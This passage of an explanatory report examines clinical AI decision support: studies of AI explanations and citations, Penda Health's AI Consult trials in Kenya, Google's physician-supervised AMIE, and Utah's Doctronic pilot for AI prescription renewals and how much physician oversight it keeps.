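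|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Showing the AI's reasoning helped physicians, but showing a list of diagnoses didn't reliably help. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find errors. However, the first diagnosis on the list was right less often than the diagnosis in either single-diagnosis format, so the quality of the advice, rather than its presentation, may explain some of the gap. The list also ranked diagnoses without giving probabilities, such as 40%, 35% and 25%, so radiologists couldn't see whether the second diagnosis was nearly as likely as the first.

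### Explanations and citations

Developers often offer explanations as a safeguard, in the hope that physicians who see why the software reached its answer can spot a bad reason. In an early test, a 2023 vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues, advice from a systematically biased model cut clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. *AI Consilium* notes that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

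A larger study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes experiments in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with the help of an AI prediction. Some saw only the prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

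Lay people used an AI to help them tell melanoma from harmless moles. When they saw only the AI's prediction, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points if the prediction was right and fell by 14.6 points if it was wrong. When a written explanation came with the prediction, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

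The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible conditions. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that they improved by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with written explanations, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The explanations did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help a physician decide when to ask for a second opinion.

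MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* summarises the study as showing that incorrect AI did not mislead clinicians. That seems too strong. Wrong advice does harm by changing right answers to wrong ones, and without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. In the Lahore trial, the comparison group scored about 85%, so wrong advice could have lowered scores much more. Xu and colleagues also found that physicians did worse with wrong advice if they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis, so the order of the steps affected them even if the explanations didn't.

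Citations seem a better safeguard, because a physician can check them against the claim. CORA, the system in the dermatology study, retrieved passages from guidelines and a textbook and cited them with its answer. The physicians rated whether each passage supported that answer before they decided whether to change their own. The ratings made a large difference:

| | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one did |
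|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when the citations looked irrelevant, but when one looked supportive, they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. A cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. To catch this, the physician has to ask whether the passage also rules out the alternatives, which takes more thought than checking that it fits.

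The last row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who were already unsure of their own answers may have been more likely both to see support for the AI's answer and to change their minds, which would exaggerate the effect of the citations. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

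### From vignettes to clinics

Almost all of these results come from written cases or stored images. They overstate the harm in at least one respect, because researchers plant far more errors than a good tool makes. In Lahore, half of the recommendations shown to the group given flawed advice were wrong. If only 5% were wrong, and each error still lowered scores by 28 points, the average loss would be 1.4 points instead of 14, before counting any benefit from the correct advice. The Lahore figure measures how physicians respond to errors, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm ChatGPT does in practice.

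Physicians also have more chances to notice a mistake in a clinic than in a vignette, which usually ends with their first answer. In a clinic, they can examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague, and if the patient gets worse on the wrong treatment, the team has a reason to reconsider.

Other differences suggest that physicians might catch fewer errors in practice than in these experiments. The Lahore physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, without interruptions or a full waiting room. A vignette also contains facts that somebody has already judged relevant. And if errors are rare, a physician who has seen 200 correct recommendations may check the next one less carefully than a participant who has just found two mistakes in six cases. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure that effect.

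*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to real consultations by testing spoken ones in which the AI made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. It too reports a sign of overreliance. Vignettes are therefore good evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained physicians, and an inexpensive way to compare different displays. Measuring how often patients are harmed requires studies in live clinics, such as those where Penda Health tested its AI Consult tool.

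## Who judges first: Penda Health's AI Consult and Google's supervised AMIE

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, and records more than 1,000 visits a day. Clinical officers, who study for three years and then work under supervision for one, see most of the patients. Penda's software, AI Consult, reads what the clinical officer has written and comments on it. In the supervised version of Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), the AI first questions the patient by text chat and drafts a diagnosis and a plan, and a physician reviews the draft later. A licensed professional makes the decision in both arrangements, but the physician supervising AMIE starts from the AI's draft rather than from the patient.

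### Comments on the clinician's own notes

Penda's first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a later version that runs automatically. It sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the clinical officer leaves one of five fields: main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or drugs. The reply usually takes less than three seconds.

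Penda first ran the check only when patients went on to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinical officer had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to change them. Letting the clinician decide first therefore works better if the AI's comment arrives before the patient hears the decision.

The reply appears as one of three signals. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the clinical officer can open or ignore. A red signal opens a pop-up about a safety-critical problem. The clinical officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the record unchanged. The thresholds between colours are written instructions and examples for the model, not numbers. For instance, missing vital signs trigger a red signal. Gaps in the patient's history triggered red signals too often in early tests, so Penda relaxed that rule.

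### Fewer errors in the records

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the warnings they would have received. The study covered 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it. The main comparison began on 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

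The error rates in this table, with and without the tool, are derived from the published reductions. The last column covers visits whose final signal was green in the group with the tool, or would have been green in the group without it.

| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Without the tool | With the tool | Final signal green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 28% | 19% | 14.5% |
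| Tests | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 35% | 31% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 35% | 29% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 57% | 50% | 33.6% |

AI Consult prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, which is a lot for software that costs a few cents per patient. By the panel's standards, half of the visits with the tool still had a treatment error. Even among visits the tool marked green, one in five had a diagnostic error. The rate of testing errors was about the same whatever colour the tool showed.

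The panel saw only the records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care, especially for history-taking, where the reduction in errors was largest. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. That makes the absolute error rates uncertain, but it can't easily explain a difference between the groups, because the panel rated both the same way.

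OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians on the panel. Several authors work for OpenAI or Penda. OpenAI describes the project as a partnership in which Penda built the tool.

### Getting clinicians to act on red warnings

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red signal unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. At the start, this was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the warnings resolved hardly more problems than those who couldn't. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in the first month, with a confidence interval from 11.1% fewer to 3.0% more.

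Penda then had colleagues at each clinic coach clinicians who weren't using the tool much, and managers showed each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Penda also made the software faster and more reliable during the first month, which may explain part of the drop. Still, a clinic that installs the software without similar coaching and feedback should probably expect results closer to the first month's.

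When managers rank clinicians by unresolved warnings, they count a justified override as a failure. This gives clinicians a reason to follow a warning even when it is wrong. One clinical officer complained that the tool showed red for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Penda had reviewed the red warnings and found them generally good, so the pressure to resolve them probably helped on balance. Counting only the overrides that a reviewer considers unjustified would keep most of that benefit and leave clinicians free to disagree with the tool.

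Patients whose clinicians had AI Consult didn't clearly do better. Among patients who answered Penda's call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Feeling better is also a weak measure of good care here. Patients given inappropriate drugs were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the drugs.

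Penda staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One concerned an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The software had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but this was early in the first month, when red warnings didn't appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The other report concerned a young adult with chest pain whose clinician didn't have the tool. The software ran in the background without showing its warnings, and it had flagged that case red too. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice caused harm, and three in which it failed to suggest a safer alternative.

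### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, focused mainly on patients' health. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Nature Medicine published the results on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

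The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result probably changed direction after adjustment because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the group with the tool and 24 in the other.

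The result is consistent with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure. That was an ambitious target because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. Two other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda's managers had done so in the earlier study. The trial also began in the same clinics four days after that study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the software.

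Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 records from the trial. The odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high when the clinician had the tool (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). But clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics for fever, diagnosing high blood pressure or referring malnourished children.

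The family physicians also examined 1,000 red warnings. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They then judged how the clinical officers had responded:

| Response to the red warning | Justified | Not justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Followed it in part | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Didn't follow it | 18 | 214 | 232 |

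When clinical officers rejected a warning, the panel agreed with them in only 18 of 232 cases. In the vignette trials with planted errors, physicians lost accuracy by accepting wrong advice, but here clinicians more often erred by rejecting good advice. The panel may be too harsh, because the record doesn't always show that a patient refused a test or couldn't pay for it. But even if half of the other 214 rejections were justified for such reasons, the remaining 107 would far outnumber the 15 warnings that clinicians wrongly followed.

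The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design, analysis or reporting. However, OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, and two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda. The trial is still much more independent than the 2025 study, but it took place in the same clinics, which already had regular audits and feedback. Clinics with weaker supervision might gain more from the tool, or might find it harder to get clinicians to act on it.

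### A draft for the physician to sign

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, designed a version of AMIE that leaves diagnosis and treatment to a licensed professional. This version may ask about symptoms and medical history but may not give individual advice, which they define as a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. A separate program checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE replied that it couldn't provide a diagnosis. At the end of the chat, AMIE tells the patient that a physician will receive the transcript.

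AMIE then writes a standard clinical note covering what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The reviewing physician sees the transcript, note and message side by side on one screen. They can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient learns the diagnosis only after this step. The physician can review the case whenever it suits them because nobody has to watch the chat live.

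The team tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases. Actors played each case three times by text chat, once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a physician's oversight). The human interviewers had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write the same documents. More experienced physicians reviewed the results without knowing who had conducted the interview, and independent physicians rated most aspects of the outcome.

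| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Correct first diagnosis (scored by software) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

AMIE also covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms that the case designers considered important, more than either group of clinicians. The comparison is unfair to the clinicians, because physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses during a consultation, and those tested had not been trained to withhold them or to consult by text. Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The study shows that AMIE is good at this task, but not that it is better than an ordinary appointment.

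### What the reviewers changed

Physicians' edits to AMIE's drafts improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases (7%) and made it worse in 13. When clinicians wrote the drafts, edits improved the diagnosis in 17% to 20% of cases. A better draft has fewer errors for a reviewer to correct and more correct answers that an edit can make wrong. Independent raters approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of AMIE's cases, mainly because they disagreed with the edits.

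The raters may have misjudged some of the edits. Reviewers often shortened AMIE's long notes and sometimes removed its reasons for the diagnosis. A rater might count these cuts as a loss even if a colleague would welcome them. The reviewers also consistently corrected details that AMIE had got wrong. One note left out the pain in the patient's upper right abdomen and therefore treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The transcript mentioned the pain, but a physician who read only the note would have found it convincing. The review is therefore independent only if the physician also reads the transcript.

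Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. Typing slows a consultation, so the saving over an ordinary appointment may be smaller. In interviews, reviewers described the work as demanding and said they wanted to be able to ask the patient questions directly. A physician with a long queue of drafts could save much more time by skipping the transcripts (whether the law allows approval in batches is a separate question), but would miss errors like the one about the gallbladder.

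### AMIE with real patients

A later version of AMIE talked to 100 patients with urgent care appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that it worked safely under close supervision. A physician watched each chat live, ready to stop it, and spoke with the patient afterwards. No physician had to stop a chat, but physicians made remarks to patients on three occasions, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

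The AMIE study did not test delayed sign-off, because AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses at the end of the chat, up to five days before they saw a clinician. The study also had no comparison group and was limited to patients who spoke English and could use a computer. It excluded pregnancy and mental health problems.

For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and put it first in 56%. These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgment without a confirming test, and most clinicians had access to AMIE's list before they saw the patient. If the list influenced them, the study still counted their agreement as evidence that AMIE was right. AMIE did tend to be more accurate in these 52 cases than in the 46 that a test confirmed, but the 52 may also have been simpler.

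Raters who didn't know the source found AMIE's and the clinicians' lists of diagnoses similar in quality, but they preferred the clinicians' plans on cost and practicality. In 16 of 60 surveys, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's summary or transcript before the appointment. This did little harm here because the clinician examined the patient anyway. It would be much more serious if the review were the patient's only contact with a physician.

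Google employees co-wrote both AMIE studies. In the Boston study, they worked with physicians from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, who supervised the chats and rated the results. The evidence for AMIE is therefore much weaker than the evidence for AI Consult, which outside researchers have tested in a randomised trial with thousands of patients.

### How the order affects the decision

Neither company's studies compared the two orders, but they suggest different risks. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees or gives. A physician who opens AMIE's draft sees the software's diagnosis before forming their own. Wrong suggestions did more harm in this order in Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiments. AMIE's designers could test for the same effect by having some reviewers write down a diagnosis from the transcript before they see the draft, though this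 would use up part of the time saved.

At Penda, clinicians are more likely to anchor on their own judgment, which would help explain the 214 good warnings they rejected. The software still has some influence on them, because it comments on the patient's history before they enter a diagnosis. It reads only what the clinician has written. In three of the 12 safety reports, it couldn't have helped because the record lacked the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete.

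Each order also catches different problems. AMIE asks every patient a long series of questions, which can bring up symptoms a hurried clinician wouldn't ask about, but it can't examine anyone. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, a sign of a possible heart defect. A text chat with the parents wouldn't have picked up that sound. Njeri credits AI Consult with the discovery, saying "That's something I would have missed on any other day," and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. This is one case, and the trial doesn't show how often such discoveries happen.

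AI Consult adds work to each visit, whereas AMIE is meant to remove it. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At 1,000 visits a day, the extra 3.4 minutes would add up to about 57 hours of clinicians' time. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may shrink as clinicians get used to the tool, or when managers press them less to act on it. Google's *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) presents AMIE as a way to give physicians back time with their patients. The Boston study couldn't show such a time saving, because every chat took up a supervising physician's time and the patient still had an appointment.

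The effect on skill is the least certain. Over the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the software's first reply was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult and didn't fall among those without it. The clinicians with AI Consult seem to have learned to avoid some problems before any warning appeared, although part of this may be learning to write notes that don't trigger a red reply. Taking the tool away for a few weeks would show whether the skill lasts, but Penda may be reluctant to try. Korom told TIME, "We probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this."

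Agweyu and colleagues warn that long-term reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills. The risk is probably greater with AMIE, because the physician no longer takes the history or produces the first diagnosis. An experienced physician can review AMIE's drafts using skills learned from years of seeing patients, but a trainee who mostly edits drafts would have fewer chances to learn those skills.

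## Utah's AI prescription renewals

In the AMIE study with actors, a physician had to approve each diagnosis before the patient learned it. Utah is trying a similar arrangement for prescription renewals, but plans to phase out physician approval. The state announced the pilot on 6 January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs a chatbot that decides whether to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions.

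Normally only a licensed professional may authorise a renewal. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive such rules for one company to see how its product performs. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The office, Doctronic and the state's licensing division signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals.

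### What the software may renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, including blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and vitamins. The software may renew only drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days, and the software may not change the dose. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

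Patients first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software then looks up their prescriptions in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. The chatbot asks about the drug and its dose, the condition it treats, how well it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent health changes, and whether the patient has had the appropriate lab tests. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the request to a Doctronic physician. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* lists the price as $4 per renewal.

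The software must escalate a case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, the drug may be causing complications, or the case is too complex for the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. This is deferral, as in the mammography tools, but the agreement gives no numerical thresholds for the triggers.

Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed, but not blood tests or new diagnoses, so the check depends heavily on what the patient knows. Metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, can become unsafe when the kidneys fail. A patient who hasn't understood her last kidney test could answer every question honestly and still have it renewed.

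### From full review to sampling

The signed agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

News reports disagreed about how many prescriptions physicians would check first. In Fox 13's *Utah launches state-approved AI program to handle prescription refills*, the head of the commerce department referred to the first 250 transactions, while Becker's Hospital Review reported 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs. The number in the signed text was 250 patients in total, but the state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately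 after 250 prescriptions in that group, if the office approves. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advances.

The agreement requires physicians to review every case in phase two, and the changes that the office lists don't alter this. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in that phase, but sampling doesn't start until phase three. Phase two still gives patients less protection than phase one, because a physician may find a mistake only after the patient has started taking the tablets.

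In phase three, most mistakes would go unseen. Suppose the software renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten of them are dangerous. A 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. If the sample includes one, the other nine patients benefit only if Doctronic looks for similar cases. Sampling can show over several months that the software has become worse, but it can't replace a check of each patient's prescription.

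The agreement also sets no minimum rate at which physicians must agree with the software for Doctronic to advance, although Doctronic must report that rate. Utah's later pilot with Legion Health, which covers some psychiatric drugs, does set minimums. The rate must exceed 98% in the first 250 requests and reach 99% in the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

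In July 2026, Doctronic told the Associated Press that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)), but its pilot was still in phase one in August, according to Fierce Healthcare. The pilot's 12 months end in October 2026, and the office says that continuing it would require a new decision.

### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that gives roughly:

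| Software's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87 found it overly cautious |

The state also reported a higher figure of 97% for the recommended renewals. This figure counts renewals that at least one of two physicians approved. A second physician reviewed the 65 queried renewals and approved about 43, which, added to the 655 the first physician approved, gives about 698 of 720.

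A second review of this kind can only raise the figure, because it applies only to renewals that the first physician queried. Second physicians would probably have queried some of the 655 as well. To estimate how many, assume that the two physicians are interchangeable. In 6% of all recommended renewals (97% minus 91%), the first physician had a query and the second did not. The reverse should then happen equally often, so the second physician would have queried about 43 of the 655. On that assumption:

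| Standard | Share of recommended renewals |
|---|---|
| At least one of two physicians approves | 97% |
| One physician approves | 91% |
| Both physicians approve | 85% |

The assumption may be wrong, especially if the second physicians knew that a colleague had already queried the renewal. Doctronic could measure this instead by having second physicians review a random sample of all recommended renewals without knowing the first physician's verdict. That would also test a claim in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, that physicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. Second reviews of only the queried renewals can't establish that claim.

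If the claim is true, it complicates the use of pass marks. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's standard of more than 98%, but one competent physician's renewals might not meet it either if another judged them. A pilot with a high pass mark therefore needs a fair way to settle disagreements about both approvals and queries.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, and the company benefits if the pilot advances. They queried roughly one renewal in 11, so they weren't approving everything, but outside reviewers would make the figures more convincing. The state has started an independent review, but no results had appeared by August.

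The physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the software had gathered. Outside reviewers who saw only the same files could miss the same omissions. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer, the software and both physicians could agree on a dangerous renewal. To find such cases, somebody would have to compare a sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records, or call the patients.

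The 31% of escalations that physicians found overly cautious matter less for safety. The office has said publicly that it welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay, but some of the 193 justified escalations would probably also become automatic renewals.

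About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. This record is reassuring about phase one, in which a physician can stop a bad renewal, but it is much weaker evidence of how patients would fare without that physician.

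### What 250 reviewed cases can show

Suppose that physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The software could still make serious errors, because a rare error may simply not have come up yet. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no error in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

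If physicians find no serious errors in n cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. A clean record in the 250 cases of phase one would therefore be compatible with an error rate as high as 1.2%, or 12 serious errors per 1,000 renewals. If phase two added 1,000 clean cases, the bound would fall to about 0.24%. To rule out an error rate above one in 1,000, physicians would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

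These bounds are for the average renewal, not for each drug. If the 250 cases were spread evenly over about 190 drugs, each drug would have little more than one, and one case without an error can't rule out even a very high error rate for that drug. Requests won't be spread evenly. The original drug list put flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms and can itself be dangerous, in the same class as common statins and blood pressure tablets. Flecainide could therefore have advanced to phase two without a physician reviewing any of its renewals under the original rule, and even under the new one if the groups follow these classes.

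The new rule is still a clear improvement for some drugs. The class of blood thinners and related drugs includes only five, so 250 cases would average 50 for each. But one of the five is aspirin, and the class could pass mostly on easy aspirin renewals, with few cases involving the riskier drugs. Requiring a minimum number of cases for each high-risk drug would prevent this.

The rule of three also works only if reviewers notice every serious error. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had the right answer kept it only about 65% of the time when given wrong advice. If Doctronic's reviewers caught 65% of serious errors, the bound after 250 clean cases would be 3/(250 × 0.65), or about 1.8%. They may do better, since checking a renewal is a different task. Adding a few deliberately flawed renewals to their queue, and stopping them before dispatch, could test this.

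Whether 1.2% is too high depends partly on how well renewals are handled now. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little time for each. The office concedes that national data on how thoroughly clinicians check them are limited. A chatbot that asks every patient about side effects and interactions might make fewer errors than a hurried clinician. To compare the two directly, researchers would send the same requests to both and have independent physicians judge the results.

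### The licensing board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on physician licensing, heard about the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that every renewal requires a clinician to consider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

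The board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, told AP that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. For example, he said, blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. At a board meeting in March, he said he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*.

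The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. KUER noted that the letter didn't give those professionals' overall conclusions. In a separate statement, the department attributed the board's concerns to misperceptions and said the law hadn't required it to consult the board.

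The state's first point is a good answer to the charge that patients were already getting renewals without a physician, but not to the objection to phases two and three, which are the reason for the pilot. The American College of Physicians (ACP) acknowledged the current reviews and objected specifically to a system that would approve renewals without a physician's review at the time. Daniel Aaron, a law professor and physician at the University of Utah, told KUER that the state should suspend and redesign the pilot, partly because he doubts it will produce reliable data.

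Leaving the state medical board out was also a practical mistake. The signed agreement provides for sharing performance results with the board, so the parties evidently expected it to have a role. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group, which also discusses new proposals.

### The case for easier renewals

Supporters of the pilot point to patients who run out of medicine. Doctronic notes in its proposal that all but five Utah counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for a first appointment. These patients may have to choose between renewing through the chatbot and going without medicine. For someone with high blood pressure, stopping treatment may well be riskier than renewing a prescription based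 on incomplete information.

The office and Doctronic both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medicine as prescribed. Easier renewals can help only some of these patients, because many can't afford the drug, forget to take it or decide to stop. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription, but he includes cost in that share. About three months into the pilot, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

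Utah already allows some renewals on limited information. A pharmacist may give an emergency refill of a drug the patient currently uses, without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Telehealth physicians often renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they can't see. The office argues that requiring Doctronic to get the full record would hold it to a higher standard than these services. But it admits the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist talks to the patient and may know them, and an emergency physician can examine them. Information about changes over time matters most in chronic disease, which Doctronic treats.

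In May the office considered requiring access to the patient's health record, or a free telehealth appointment, for every renewal. It recommended only that Doctronic be required to offer both and note the reason if a patient declines. The office argued that a strict rule would shut out some patients who have no regular doctor, the people most likely to benefit, and that the list already excludes the drugs for which the record matters most.

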